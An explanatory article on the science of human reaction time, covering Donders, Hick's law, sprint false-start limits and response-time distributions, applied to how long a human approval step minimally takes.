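# How fast people can respond: laboratory limits on reaction time and the minimum length of a human approval step

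## What a reaction time measures

Reaction time is the interval between the onset of a signal and the start of a person's response to it. For example, a lamp lights, a person presses a key, and a clock records the time between the two, usually in milliseconds (ms), or thousandths of a second. Since the 1860s, physiologists and psychologists have used such measurements to estimate how long people need to recognise something and decide how to respond. This field is called mental chronometry. Its results also bear on how quickly a person can approve or refuse an action that is about to happen.

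In practice the clock stops a little later than the definition implies, because most laboratories record the moment a switch closes. *Events in context*, a 2024 paper on how researchers describe events in brain experiments, criticises this habit because it treats a key press as if it had no duration and ignores the brain and muscle activity that leads up to it. Bompas, Sumner and Hedge (2024), in *Non-Decision Time*, put the delay between the first electrical activity in the muscle and the recorded response at about 50 to 100 ms, depending on the movement and the device. In a 200 ms reaction, a quarter to a half of the time may therefore pass after the muscle has begun to work.

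### Simple, go/no-go and choice tasks

Most of the literature relies on three tasks, which Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders* illustrates with lamps and buttons. In a simple reaction task, there is one lamp and one button, and the person presses as soon as the lamp lights, so only the timing is uncertain. A choice reaction task has two lamps, each with its own button, so the correct response depends on which lamp lights. The go/no-go task has two lamps but one button, and the person presses for one lamp and does nothing for the other. This requires telling the lamps apart but not choosing between buttons.

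The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders noticed that people waiting tensely for a flash of light would also respond, against their will, to a sound, a knock or an electric shock. He concluded in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The Speed of Mental Processes", 1868) that people doing the simple task respond as soon as they become aware that something has happened, without waiting until they know what it is.

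### Donders's subtraction

The idea of timing a thought came from the timing of nerves. In 1850 Hermann von Helmholtz measured the speed of a nerve impulse, although Johannes Müller, the leading physiologist of the early nineteenth century, had predicted that nobody would ever find a way to do it. Helmholtz stimulated a frog's motor nerve at two distances from the muscle, measured how much later the muscle twitched when the impulse had farther to go, and calculated a speed of roughly 30 metres per second.

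Donders wanted to do the same for mental acts. An English digest of his work printed in 1869, *Physiology and Pathology of the Brain and Nervous System*, gives his average simple reaction times as a seventh of a second for touch, a sixth for hearing and a fifth for sight. Donders listed twelve steps that had to fit into that interval, from the excitation of the sense organ to the moment the muscle overcomes the resistance of the signalling device. He could estimate only the time taken by nerve conduction. Subtracting this left less than a tenth of a second for the mental part, and the data did not rule out that it took no time at all. He therefore added a mental act to the task and measured how much longer the response took.

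In the first experiment, Donders fixed electrodes to both feet and asked people to respond to a mild shock on one foot with the hand on the same side. They took 66 ms longer when they did not know which foot would receive the shock. His best-known figures come from experiments with speech. Donders and another person sat before a phonautograph, an instrument that traces sound waves on a turning cylinder, while a tuning fork vibrating 261 times a second marked the time. The other person called out a syllable such as "ki", and Donders repeated it as fast as he could.

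| Task | What the listener had to do | Average | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Repeat a syllable known in advance | 201 ms | 170.5 ms |
| Go/no-go | Repeat one particular syllable, stay silent for the rest | 237 ms | 212.6 ms |
| Choice | Repeat whichever syllable came | 284 ms | 237.5 ms |

The choice task took 284 − 201 = 83 ms longer than the simple one. Donders interpreted this as the time needed to recognise the syllable and select the matching response. The go/no-go task requires recognition but no selection between responses, so recognition alone accounts for 237 − 201 = 36 ms, leaving 47 ms for selection.

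These numbers are uncertain. They come from 38 responses by one man on one evening. Subtracting the fastest responses instead of the averages gives 42 ms for recognition and 25 ms for selection, which reverses their order. The estimate for recognition also ranges from about 16 to about 45 ms across the three recordings that make up the data. Many of Donders's other subjects could not do the go/no-go task to his satisfaction, because they occasionally spoke when they should have stayed silent. He discarded a whole series after one such error, because he could no longer trust that the speaker had waited to recognise the syllable on the other trials.

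### The objection to subtracting

Subtraction gives the right answer only if the added step leaves all the others unchanged, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion. Donders had raised a similar doubt about Helmholtz's experiments on people, which compared reactions to touches at two points on the skin and attributed the whole difference to travel time along the nerve. The brain is unlikely to take exactly the same time to process both touches.

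The same doubt applies to the syllables. A speaker who knows that "ki" is coming can hold tongue and lips ready for it, which isn't possible when the syllable could be anything. If an unprepared speaker needs 20 ms more to produce the sound, only 63 of the 83 ms belong to the mental step, and the subtraction overstates its length by nearly a third.

Later experiments gave the critics evidence. *Predicting Human Performance IV* (Teichner and Krebs, 1972), a review of choice reactions to visual signals, cites a 1966 study by Forrin and Morin in which go/no-go responses were slower than choice responses. By Donders's logic, the time for selection would then be negative. Forrin and Morin suggested that holding back a response to the wrong signals takes extra time, but other investigators found support for this only with eight or more possible signals. *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing*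 (2004), a textbook chapter, puts more weight on practice. It argues that people quickly become expert at whatever they repeat, so the difference between the two times means little unless they are equally expert at both tasks.

Recordings of brain activity have since allowed more direct tests of Donders's ideas, with mixed results. One method measures the time between the response and an earlier change in the brain's electrical activity that accompanies preparation of one hand to move. Using this measure, *Unequal motor durations under simple-, go/no-go, and choice-RT tasks* (2011) reports that the last, motor part of the reaction differs in length between the tasks, which contradicts pure insertion. *An ERP study of cognitive architecture and the insertion of mental processes* (2011) supports Donders. It compared activity over the motor areas in a choice task and a go/no-go task, and found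 a component in the choice task that was absent in the go/no-go task. Both findings can be right. Selecting a response may well be a real step that only the choice task contains, even though subtracting one average from another does not give its exact duration.

According to Sanders, in *Reaction processes*, psychologists realised only in the late 1960s that nobody had seriously tested Donders's hypothesis by experiment. Saul Sternberg's *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) introduced the method that largely replaced Donders's. The experimenter keeps the task the same and varies two features, such as the brightness of the signal and the awkwardness of the rule that links signals to buttons. Suppose a dim signal alone adds 30 ms and an awkward rule alone adds 80 ms. If both together add 110 ms, the sum of the separate delays, they probably act on separate stages, but if they add 150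 ms, they probably act on the same one. The method can show that stages exist and which features affect them without adding or removing a step, but it does not measure how long each stage lasts.

### Perceiving, selecting, carrying out

For most purposes, a reaction time can be divided into three stages. Perception runs from the signal reaching the eye or ear to the person recognising it. Response selection is choosing the response that the recognised signal calls for. Execution includes the command to the muscles, their contraction, and the movement that the apparatus registers. A simple reaction needs very little perception and almost no response selection, because the person has chosen the response before the signal arrives.

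According to *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series*, the main theories in the field still share the idea that a reaction time is the sum of several such processes. It is much less clear where one process ends and the next begins. Bompas and colleagues, drawing largely on recordings from single nerve cells in monkeys, argue that the brain does not work through a task in discrete steps. Information from the eye reaches areas involved in action very early, and muscles can start to contract before the decision is final. They therefore treat recognition and response selection as one decision process, with an unavoidable delay before it while the signal travels in and another after it while the command travels out.

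The three stages are still useful for describing the order in which different kinds of work begin, but each stage can start before the previous one finishes. Because of this overlap, adding up the full duration of each stage, measured separately, will tend to give a total longer than the actual reaction time.

### What an average hides

A person's reaction time varies from one trial to the next. *Comparison of Different Response Time Outlier Exclusion Methods* (Berger and Kiefer, 2021) describes the usual distribution as roughly bell-shaped, with a tail on the slow side. The main reason for this asymmetry is that signals need a certain time to travel through the body, which rules out very short reactions, while a lapse of attention can delay a reaction with no upper limit. Donders remarked that a distraction at the moment of the signal always lengthens the reaction.

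One slow response can raise an average considerably, as in these ten made-up reaction times: 180, 185, 190, 195, 200, 205, 210, 220, 260 and 455 ms. The mean is 230 ms, although eight of the ten are faster than that. The median, which has half the values on either side, is 202.5 ms. The 455 ms response accounts for most of the difference between the mean and the median.

Researchers often model reaction times with the ex-Gaussian distribution, which treats each one as the sum of a normally distributed time (mean μ, standard deviation σ) and an exponentially distributed delay (mean τ). The overall mean is μ + τ. With μ = 300, σ = 35 and τ = 150 ms, values within the ranges that Berger and Kiefer used in their simulations, the average reaction takes 450 ms, but about one in twenty takes longer than 750 ms. A system that allows people only the average time will therefore cut off many normal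 responses.

Berger and Kiefer note that recent work does not support mapping the two parts, the bell and the exponential tail, neatly onto two mental processes. *On the efficacy of procedures to normalize Ex-Gaussian distributions* describes an early proposal of this kind, in which a central decision produces the tail, while response selection and movement produce the bell. The long tail is not always on the slow side. *Variable rather than extreme slow reaction times distinguish brain states during sustained attention* found it on the fast side for 11,291 of 21,406 participants in one large data set on sustained attention.

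Very early responses raise a different problem, because some of them are not responses to the signal. A tense person may press before the signal has had any effect, and Donders saw unpractised subjects answer before it had occurred. Berger and Kiefer put the earliest valid reactions at 100 to 200 ms. They class anything faster as a fast guess, which in a task with two alternatives should be right only about half the time. Experimenters therefore set a cutoff and discard faster responses. *Cellphone separation modulates the effects of working memory load on ex-Gaussian parameters*, a 2025 study of choice reactions, drops everything under 100 ms and loses fewer than one trial in a thousand.

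Researchers agree less about how to treat very slow responses. Many remove them, reasoning that a person who takes two seconds to press a button when a light comes on was not trying. In Berger and Kiefer's simulations, keeping all the outliers distorted comparisons between conditions more than any method of removing them did. Removing slow responses makes sense when the aim is to study people's best performance, but it means that published averages often exclude lapses of attention.

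### Three senses of "floor"

People often say that human reaction time has a floor, a value below which responses do not go. "Floor" has at least three meanings, and the values differ widely between them.

One limit on reaction time is set by nerves and muscles. Bompas and colleagues call it deadtime, the minimum delay for a signal to travel in and a command to travel out, and no genuine response can be faster. They measure it by showing a distracting stimulus and finding the earliest point at which it disturbs responses already under way. Deadtime varies with brightness, colour and size, but not with paying closer attention or deciding to be more careful.

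For alert young adults at their best, *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* cites average reaction times of 190 to 220 ms for simple reactions and 356 to 400 ms for choices between two alternatives. These averages are practical minimums for planning because nobody can be counted on to beat them repeatedly, although many individual responses are faster.

The minimum time for a considered answer is the shortest time in which a person's answer can depend on the question's content. This time increases with the amount of information to take in and weigh, so it has no single value. A person can press "yes" a fifth of a second after a page of text appears without having read a line of it. A fifth of a second is close to the average for a simple reaction and well above the limit set by nerves and muscles.

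The distinction matters most for an approval step, where an action waits until a person permits or refuses it. Simply pressing a key when a prompt appears resembles a simple reaction and can take about 200 ms, but it involves no judgement about the action. If the person has to find out what the action is and then decide whether to permit it, the step resembles a choice reaction with a far more complicated signal, and the action must wait at least as long as a considered answer takes.

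## Why the simplest response takes about 200 milliseconds

In a simple reaction, people know in advance which key to press, but they still need about 200 ms to press it after a light comes on. During that time the eye converts the light into nerve signals, the brain detects them, a command travels to the hand, and the finger pushes the key down.

### From light to key press

Receptor cells in the retina turn light into a nerve signal through a series of chemical reactions, which takes tens of milliseconds. The signal then travels to the visual cortex at the back of the brain, where electrodes on the scalp can pick up the response. *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action* reports that, in the same people, this response peaked 106 to 114 ms after an arrow appeared on a screen, and the key press came at about 265 ms. The visual response therefore peaked about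 two-fifths of the way through the reaction, although the first signals reach the cortex before the peak.

Next, the brain has to detect the change and start the prepared movement. The command runs from the motor cortex down the spinal cord and along the nerves of the arm. *The StartReact Effect on Self-Initiated Movements* (Castellote, Van den Berg and Valls-Solé, 2013) describes earlier evidence on movements people make in their own time. Slow electrical changes begin in the brain 1.5 to 2 seconds before the movement, but the pathway from the cortex to the muscles becomes more excitable only in the last 50 to 80 ms. Human motor nerves carry signals at roughly 50 metres per second, so a command takes about 20 ms to travel the metre or so from the brain to the hand.

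Physiologists call the interval between a muscle's excitation and the resulting movement the electromechanical delay. *Sprint starts and the minimum auditory reaction time* (Pain and Hibbs, 2007) puts it at 15 to 20 ms. The muscle fibres take about 10 ms of this to build up tension, and the rest goes into stretching the elastic tissue that connects muscle to bone. The finger must then travel far enough to close a switch, which helps explain why Bompas and colleagues allow 50 to 100 ms between the first muscle activity and the recorded response.

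### Why people answer sound faster than light

Donders's average reaction times were a sixth of a second for hearing and a fifth for sight, a difference of about 33 ms. Most of this difference arises in the sense organs. Sound bends tiny hairs on cells in the inner ear, which opens channels in the cells directly, without the slow chemical steps that light sets off in the retina.

Pain and Hibbs estimated the shortest possible reaction to a sound by adding up the links for a sprinter one metre from the starting signal:

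| Link | Time |
|---|---|
| Sound travels to the ear | 3 ms |
| Signal travels from the ear to the brainstem | up to 10 ms |
| Command travels from the brainstem through the spinal cord to the muscle | 50 ms |
| Muscle builds up tension and stretches the elastic tissue | 10 to 20 ms |
| Total | 73 to 83 ms |

In this estimate, the times up to the start of muscle activity come from the startle reflex, the involuntary jerk that follows a sudden loud noise. The estimate therefore leaves almost no time for the brain to process the signal, and ordinary reactions to sound take about twice as long.

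A sound can also speed up a reaction to light. Bausenhart and Ulrich (2026), in *What is prepared in temporal preparation?*, describe an experiment in which people had to respond to a visual signal and do nothing if they heard a sound on its own. They took 314 ms with the visual signal alone and 275 ms when the sound accompanied it, although they had no need to listen. One explanation is that activation from the two senses adds up and reaches the level needed for a response sooner.

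### A measurement in 1,469 adults

Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 in Rotorua, New Zealand, to measure simple reactions to light with precise timing (*Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*). A large, high-contrast bull's eye appeared for a fifth of a second to the left or right of a central cross, and participants responded by clicking a gaming mouse whose button had to move only 2 mm. Each person completed 20 practice trials and then 120 test trials, with each bull's eye appearing 1 to 1.8 seconds after the previous one had appeared. The researchers counted only responses between 110 and 1,000 ms.

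The average response time was 231 ms. To find out how much of this came from the equipment, the researchers held a light sensor to the monitor and found that the image appeared 11.0 ms late. They also took a mouse apart and closed its switch electronically, which showed that the computer registered a click 6.8 ms late. Subtracting these two delays, 17.8 ms in total, leaves 213 ms.

Reaction time rose slightly with age, by 0.55 ms per year, from a corrected average of 200 ms in people aged 18 to 24 to 222 ms in those aged 59 to 65. Over 40 years the rise comes to 22 ms, which is less than the standard deviation between people (27 ms) or between one person's trials (40 ms). Sex and education made no significant difference. A second experiment, with 189 Californians aged 18 to 82, gave an average of 238 ms and a rise of 0.45 ms per year of age.

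The participants also took a finger-tapping test, which measured how long each needed to press a button. Subtracting this from the reaction time left 131 ms, which Woods and colleagues call stimulus detection time. Detection time did not increase with age, so they conclude that older people detect the signal as quickly as younger people but take longer to press the button.

This is a version of Donders's subtraction and has the same weakness. It assumes that a press takes as long in answer to a signal as in rapid tapping. The 131 ms may also include the monitor's 11 ms delay and the time the command takes to reach the hand, so it is safer to read the figure as the time for everything before the press.

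The reasons people slow with age may differ from the reasons some young people react faster than others. *The Speed of Neural Visual Motion Perception and Processing* reports that visual processing accounted for most of the differences in reaction time among young elite table tennis players, while motor processes played little or no part.

### Why published averages differ so much

Earlier large studies found longer reaction times. Woods and colleagues list the following, among others, all for simple reactions to visual signals:

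| Study | People | Ages | Test trials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krieg and colleagues, 2001 | 4,896 | 20–59 | 40 | 233 ms |
| Deary, Liewald and Nissan, 2011 (response box) | 150 | 18–80 | 20 | 256 ms |
| Vincent and colleagues, 2012 | 107,413 | 17–65 | 2 × 40 | 261 ms |
| Deary, Liewald and Nissan, 2011 (personal computer) | 150 | 18–80 | 20 | 274 ms |
| Reeves and colleagues, 2006 | 2,261 | 17–46 | 25 | 285 ms |
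| Deary and Der, 2005 | 1,930 | 16–63 | 20 | 328 ms |
| Deary, Der and Ford, 2001 | 900 | 55 | 20 | 358 ms |
| Bugg and colleagues, 2006 | 196 | 20–89 | 32 | 397 ms |

The highest average exceeds the lowest by 164 ms. Age can explain little of this difference, since at 0.55 ms per year, 20 years adds 11 ms. Equipment matters more, because some computers add up to 100 ms. Deary, Liewald and Nissan recorded times 18 ms longer with a personal computer than with a response box. Procedure also affects the average. Bugg and colleagues, whose average was the longest, gave no practice trials. The brightness of the signal, the force needed to press the button and the rule for discarding slow responses also have an effect. Many of the studies did not report these details, and Woods and colleagues write that the origin of the variation "remains obscure". Woods is affiliated with the company that makes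 the software used in the experiments, and the company benefits from the conclusion that precise software matters.

Online tests can give very different results. According to Neuroscience News' *A Variety of Factors Beyond Age Influence Reaction Time*, reactions slowed by 7 ms per year of age among 75,666 people who took a web-based test called MindCrowd. This is about 13 times the rate in New Zealand and would add 280 ms over 40 years. Equipment is unlikely to account for a difference this large, though older participants may have had slower computers. Familiarity with computers and attention to the task probably also contributed.

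### Whether people have slowed since Galton

Francis Galton measured reaction times in Britain between 1884 and 1893, and his averages for visual signals were only 181 to 189 ms. In 2013, Woodley, te Nijenhuis and Murphy argued that people had become slower since then. They took this as evidence that general intelligence had declined, because people with faster reactions tend to do better on intelligence tests.

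Woods and colleagues disagree, partly because modern computers add delays and partly because of how Galton kept his records. An earlier analysis of his notebooks concluded that he recorded only each person's fastest of three attempts. If someone's reaction times follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the fastest of three averages about 0.85σ below the mean. With σ = 50 ms, the difference is about 42 ms. Adding that to Galton's 185 ms gives an average of 227 ms, slower than the 213 ms in New Zealand.

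Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy (2015), in *The Victorians were still faster than us*, accept a smaller correction, which raises Galton's average to about 208 ms, but still find a slowdown compared with large British studies of people aged about 18 to 30. A smaller correction is reasonable because reaction times have a long tail on the slow side, which puts the fastest of three closer to the mean. But the youngest New Zealanders averaged 200 ms after correction for equipment, which is no slower than 208 ms. The case for a slowdown therefore depends heavily on how much equipment delay one assumes in the later British studies.

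### How far the figure can be pushed down

A stronger signal shortens the reaction, but with diminishing returns. The usual description is Piéron's law, named after the French psychologist Henri Piéron:

RT = t₀ + kI^(−β)

Here I is the intensity of the signal, k and β are positive constants, and t₀ is the time that remains however strong the signal becomes. If t₀ = 180 ms, k = 100 ms and β = 0.3, the reaction takes 280 ms at an intensity of 1. Making the signal ten times stronger reduces this to 230 ms, the next tenfold increase to 205 ms, and the one after that to 193 ms. Brightening a dim warning light therefore shortens reaction time much more than brightening one that is already bright.

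People also respond faster when they know when the signal will come. If a warning always precedes the signal by the same interval, people learn the interval and prepare for the moment it ends. Bausenhart and Ulrich report that reactions are slower when this fixed interval is longer, because people judge long intervals less precisely. Intervals below about 200 to 400 ms leave too little time to prepare.

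If the interval between signals varies from trial to trial, reactions are slower overall, but they become faster the longer the person has waited. In the experiment in New Zealand, this happened because the signal became more likely as the wait went on. The interval had five equally likely lengths, so the chance of a signal was one in five at the earliest moment. If none came, the chance rose to one in four at the next moment, then to one in three and one in two, and at the last moment the signal was certain. Reactions were about 28 ms faster after the longest wait than after the shortest.

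In sprinting, the starter fires the gun some time after telling the athletes to get set. *Fixed gunfire timing leads to shorter reaction time with higher reliability* found that sprinters reacted faster when this interval was always the same than when it varied. The rules do not prescribe an interval, so the starter can vary it to make the gun hard to predict.

Training seems to do little to speed up people who already know the task well. Participants in New Zealand slowed slightly over their 120 trials, from 228 to 237 ms, apparently from fatigue. Olympic sprinters have practised their starts for years, and Lipps, Galecki and Ashton-Miller (2011), in *On the Implications of a Sex Difference in the Reaction Times*, think more practice would make their reactions more consistent but not shorten the fastest ones.

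### Movements released by a startling sound

A very loud sound can make people start a prepared movement much sooner than usual, which researchers call the StartReact effect. In experiments by Valls-Solé and colleagues, people began moving in less than 100 ms when a 130-decibel sound accompanied the signal to move. The movement looks normal, as if the person had stored it in advance and the sound had triggered it through a fast pathway.

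In *Early and Unintentional Release of Planned Motor Actions during Motor Cortical Preparation*, MacKinnon, Allen and colleagues (2013) used the effect to find out when people prepare a movement. Nine men held a rod with a small weight attached and let go of it when they heard a tone. In one condition, a warning always came 3.5 seconds before the tone, and the men had practised letting go at the same moment as the tone. In the other, there was no warning and the tone came at a random moment. On some trials, the researchers also played a startling sound before or with the tone.

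When the timing was predictable, a startling sound 1.5 seconds before the tone made the men drop the weight on about 20 per cent of trials. When the sound came 100 ms before the tone, they dropped it on over 80 per cent. The men had been told not to let go early, but they often said they could not stop themselves.

The effect also occurs when people choose for themselves when to move. Castellote and colleagues asked eight people to bend a wrist back quickly at any time within a two-second period, and sometimes played a startling sound. Some movements began well before or well after the sound and seemed unaffected by it. In a separate cluster of movements, muscle activity started an average of about 105 ms after the sound. In these cases the person had probably been about to move anyway.

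The StartReact effect works only when the person knows in advance which movement to make. A loud alarm may therefore produce a very fast key press, but it cannot make someone choose faster between two keys. It may also trigger a press the person meant to hold back.

### The 100 ms rule in sprinting

Athletics has a rule based on a supposed minimum reaction time. At major competitions, sensors in the starting blocks measure how soon each athlete pushes off after the gun. Under the 2026 to 2028 rules in Scottish Athletics' *Key Rules and Regulations* (2026), a reaction time under 0.100 seconds counts as a possible false start. The equipment sends a sound to the starter's headphones, and the starter stops the race and checks the readings to confirm who was responsible. An athlete who disputes the decision may run under protest only if the referee finds the reading obviously inaccurate.

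Since 2010, one false start has been enough to disqualify a runner. Before the World Championships in Tokyo, The Independent explained the rule with the usual justification, that the human body cannot react faster than a tenth of a second.

The limit was 120 ms until 1990, and Pain and Hibbs doubted that even 100 ms was low enough. They asked nine current and former sprinters to make ten starts in each of several conditions, using blocks with force sensors and a starting signal that came at a random moment. Five of the nine averaged less than 100 ms in at least one condition in which they were not allowed to guess. The fastest averaged 82 ms with his normal start.

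The sport's governing body commissioned a later study, which also found reactions as fast as 80 ms among seven Finnish sprinters (summarised in World Athletics, 2009). The study recommended lowering the limit to 80 or 85 ms and using high-speed cameras to detect the first visible movement of any part of the body.

Results from competition seem to contradict this. Lipps and colleagues took the fastest reaction time of each of 425 sprinters at the 2008 Beijing Olympics, which averaged 166 ms for men and 189 ms for women. From the spread of the times, they estimated that the fastest plausible reactions were 109 ms for men and 121 ms for women, and they concluded that anyone faster had anticipated the gun. The official results left out times below 100 ms, so a genuine reaction of 90 ms could not have appeared in the data. But there were no times between 100 and 117 ms either, which suggests that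 few athletes came close to the limit.

The two sets of figures come from measuring different events. Pain and Hibbs recorded the moment when the force on the blocks began to rise. Competition systems have often waited until the force has risen by a set amount, which takes longer. When Pain and Hibbs applied a simple threshold of this kind to some of their data, reaction times increased by 26 ms on average. Adding that to their highest theoretical minimum of 83 ms gives 109 ms, the same as the estimate for men in Beijing. The exact match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that both results can be right.

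The threshold also affects comparisons between men and women. Women take longer to reach the same force because they have less muscle strength on average, and Lipps and colleagues calculated that a threshold 22 per cent lower would remove the difference between the sexes. *On the apparent decrease in Olympic sprinter reaction times* (Mirshams Shahshahani, Lipps and colleagues, 2018) reports that women's reaction times had fallen sharply by the 2012 Olympics and that both sexes reacted faster in 2016. Race times had not improved in the same way. The researchers think that the timing company had lowered its thresholds, which it keeps secret, and that the athletes' reactions had not changed.

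*Sprint Start Regulation in Athletics* (2021), a review of this research, criticises the lack of scientific evidence for the 100 ms limit. It also notes that athletes begin to push with their arms before their feet, while the sensors in the starting blocks register only the feet.

Officials have applied the rule unevenly. The British sprinter Reece Prescod started 0.093 seconds after the gun in an Olympic heat in 2021, but officials let him run after a long review, according to the Toronto Star's *Olympic sprint false start failed to get off the blocks*. A year later, officials disqualified the hurdler Devon Allen from the World Championships final because they judged his start too fast, according to Cosmos' *Jumping the gun*.

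On this evidence, the rule is wrong about the human body, though it is defensible as a limit for equipment that registers a push late.

### Telling an anticipation from a fast reaction

In an anticipation, or fast guess, the person times the response by something other than the signal, such as a warning or the usual length of the wait. A well-timed guess comes shortly after the signal and looks like a very fast reaction. When the men in the experiment by MacKinnon and colleagues could predict the tone, their muscles became active 116 ms after it on average, compared with 185 ms when they had to wait for it.

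A series of response times can usually show whether someone is reacting or guessing, though a single time cannot. Reactions cluster together, while guesses spread out and sometimes come before the signal. Pain and Hibbs also had their sprinters make ten starts in which they were free to guess. The fastest athlete averaged 22 ms in these, with a standard deviation of 78 ms. In his normal starts, two times of 50 to 60 ms were probably guesses, but the other eight averaged 87 ms with a standard deviation of 4 ms. To do this by guessing, he would have had to hit a window of about 12 ms within a 3,000 ms period eight times, with a 1 in 250 chance each time.

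Experimenters discourage anticipation by varying the wait before the signal and by including catch trials, in which no signal comes and any response must be a guess. These methods cannot eliminate anticipation. Among participants tested in New Zealand, those who made more responses outside the permitted window also had shorter average reaction times. Woods and colleagues think that some of these participants' guesses fell inside the window and counted as valid reactions.

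### Values for the three floors

The best estimate of the shortest response time that nerves and muscles allow is about 80 to 85 ms for a sound, if the equipment detects the first rise in force. The evidence for light is less direct. Adding the 33 ms difference Donders found between hearing and sight gives roughly 115 ms, which is close to the 110 ms cutoff Woods and colleagues used to reject responses that were too fast.

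Alert people at their best take an average of 200 to 220 ms to respond to light, after correction for equipment delays, and about 165 to 190 ms to respond to sound. An ordinary computer often records 20 to 100 ms more, and a system designed around such equipment has to allow for the longer recorded time.

A considered answer must take at least as long as a choice between two alternatives, which takes about 350 to 400 ms on average, so simple reaction time is too short to use as its minimum.

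## Why choosing takes longer: Hick's law and its exceptions

Donders compared a known response with a choice, but the time a choice takes also depends on the number of possibilities. In 1885 Julius Merkel varied the number of possible signals from one to ten. Average reaction time rose from 187 ms with one signal to 316 ms with two and 622 ms with ten. The second signal added 129 ms, while each of the next eight added about 38 ms on average.

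*How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020), a critical review for designers of human–computer interaction (HCI), recounts how psychologists tried to explain why people respond more slowly when there are more alternatives. Many thought that a larger set of signals divided the person's attention or made each signal less effective, but they offered no formula. In 1934 G. Blank proposed that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, but did not explain why. The mathematician Claude Shannon's measure of information, published in the late 1940s, provided a reason.

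### Bits and entropy

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Suppose one of eight lamps has lit, and each was equally likely. Asking whether it is among the four on the left leaves four candidates, a similar question leaves two, and a third leaves one. The signal therefore carries three bits, one for each yes-or-no question. In general, one of n equally likely signals carries log₂ n bits, because log₂ n is the number of times n can be halved before reaching one.

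When the signals are not equally likely, a rare one carries more information than a common one. A signal with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Averaging this over all the signals, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives the entropy:

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

For example, suppose a person must approve or refuse requests. If half of them deserve refusal, each answer carries one bit and the entropy is 1 bit. If only one in 16 deserves refusal, a refusal carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits and an approval carries log₂(16/15) = 0.09 bits. The entropy is then (1/16 × 4) + (15/16 × 0.09), or about 0.34 bits. The person still has two possible answers but, on average, much less uncertainty to resolve.

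Hick's law follows from one further assumption, that people take in this information at a constant rate. If each bit takes b milliseconds and everything else in the reaction takes a, then

RT = a + bH

With n equally likely signals, this becomes RT = a + b log₂ n. Each doubling of the number of signals adds the same time, b, so going from two lamps to four adds as much time as going from four to eight. This is why the increases in Merkel's experiment became smaller.

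### Hick's ten lamps

The British psychologist William Edmund Hick published his experiments in *On the rate of gain of information* (1952). He arranged ten lamps in an irregular circle and rested each finger on a Morse key that belonged to one of them. Every five seconds a device lit a lamp at random, and he pressed the matching key. Hick was the only subject in the first experiment. He practised for more than 8,000 trials before recording over 2,400 reactions, with up to ten lamps in use, and he left out the wrong ones. (A second experiment, in which he and another person hurried and made mistakes on purpose, concerns the trade-off between speed and accuracy.)

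His fit to the results was

RT = 0.518 log₁₀(n + 1) seconds

which is the same as 156 ms for each bit in log₂(n + 1). It gives about 156 ms for one alternative, 247 ms for two and 539 ms for ten.

Hick added 1 to n because the person is uncertain about when a signal will come as well as which one it will be. Before a lamp lights, "no signal" is also a possibility, so someone watching ten lamps faces eleven possibilities. Someone watching one lamp faces two, which is one bit of information. Reaction time can then be strictly proportional to the information, with no separate constant for the eye, nerves and muscles. But log₂(n + 1) gives the correct amount of information only if "no signal" is exactly as likely as each lamp, and nothing in the experiment guarantees that.

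Hick found that log₂(n + 1) fitted better than log₂ n, but the difference is hard to detect if the formula with n has a constant term. The table compares Hick's formula with the line RT = a + b log₂ n that passes through the same values at two and ten alternatives.

| Alternatives | Hick's formula, n + 1 | Line with a constant, n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 ms | 121 ms |
| 2 | 247 ms | 247 ms |
| 5 | 403 ms | 414 ms |
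| 10 | 539 ms | 539 ms |

The two differ by at most about 11 ms for two to ten alternatives, and the difference is clear only when there is one alternative. In that case, both values are well below the 213 ms that Woods and colleagues found for simple reactions in New Zealand, although Hick was far more practised than their participants.

The psychologist A. T. Welford compared the formulas in 1968 and preferred Hick's. Teichner and Krebs rejected it after finding that the wait between a warning and the signal had very little effect in the studies they collected. The wait should matter a good deal if uncertainty about time counts as one more alternative. In an experiment by Gottsdanker and Way, people reacted faster on average when the wait varied than when it was fixed. Most later work uses the formula with a constant. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes*, a 2015 modelling paper,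 also calls that version the more plausible of the two, because the constant can absorb the delays in the senses and muscles.

### Hyman's three ways of varying information

If the amount of information determines reaction time, how the experimenter varies it should not matter. Ray Hyman tested this in *Stimulus information as a determinant of reaction time* (1953). When a lamp lit, participants said the name assigned to it. There were four participants, and each gave about 15,000 responses. Hyman varied the information by changing the number of lamps, lighting some more often than others, and making the next lamp partly predictable from the last.

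For each person, average reaction time rose in roughly a straight line with the number of bits, over a range from 0 to about 3. For the subject G.C., the line was

RT = 212 + 153H milliseconds

Hyman's result is stronger evidence for the information account than Hick's, because many theories would predict slower reactions with more lamps. It is less obvious that reactions should speed up by a predictable amount when one lamp lights more often and the number of lamps stays the same.

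If the requests in the two approval examples are as easy to recognise as Hyman's lamps, G.C.'s line gives an average response time of 212 + 153 = 365 ms with even odds, and 212 + (153 × 0.34), or about 264 ms, with one refusal in 16. Making refusals rare would therefore shorten the average response by about 100 ms.

Almost all of the time saved is on the approvals, though. In one of Hyman's conditions, a common lamp lit on 13 of every 16 trials and three rare ones lit once each. G.C. took 306 ms to answer the common lamp and 585 ms to answer the rare ones. The average over all trials was 358 ms, close to the 364 ms that the line gives for an entropy of 0.99 bits. But applied to each signal separately, the line gives 258 ms for the common lamp, which is too fast, and 824 ms for the rare ones, which is too slow.

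Liu and colleagues cite a 1963 study by Fitts, Peterson and Wolpe in which people also answered very improbable signals faster than Hick's law predicts. According to Teichner and Krebs, Broadbent and Gregory found that people took longer to answer a signal appearing on 75 per cent of trials when it was one of four possible signals than when it was one of two. The signal's probability, and therefore its information, was the same in both cases, so a person's readiness for a signal evidently depends on what other signals are possible.

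People also prepare for a particular signal, not only a particular movement. Hinrichs and Krainz asked people before each trial to guess which signal would appear. A wrong guess slowed the response by the same amount whether or not the actual signal required the same response as the guessed one. A person who expects to approve a request may therefore take longer to respond to a surprising one, even if the answer is still "approve".

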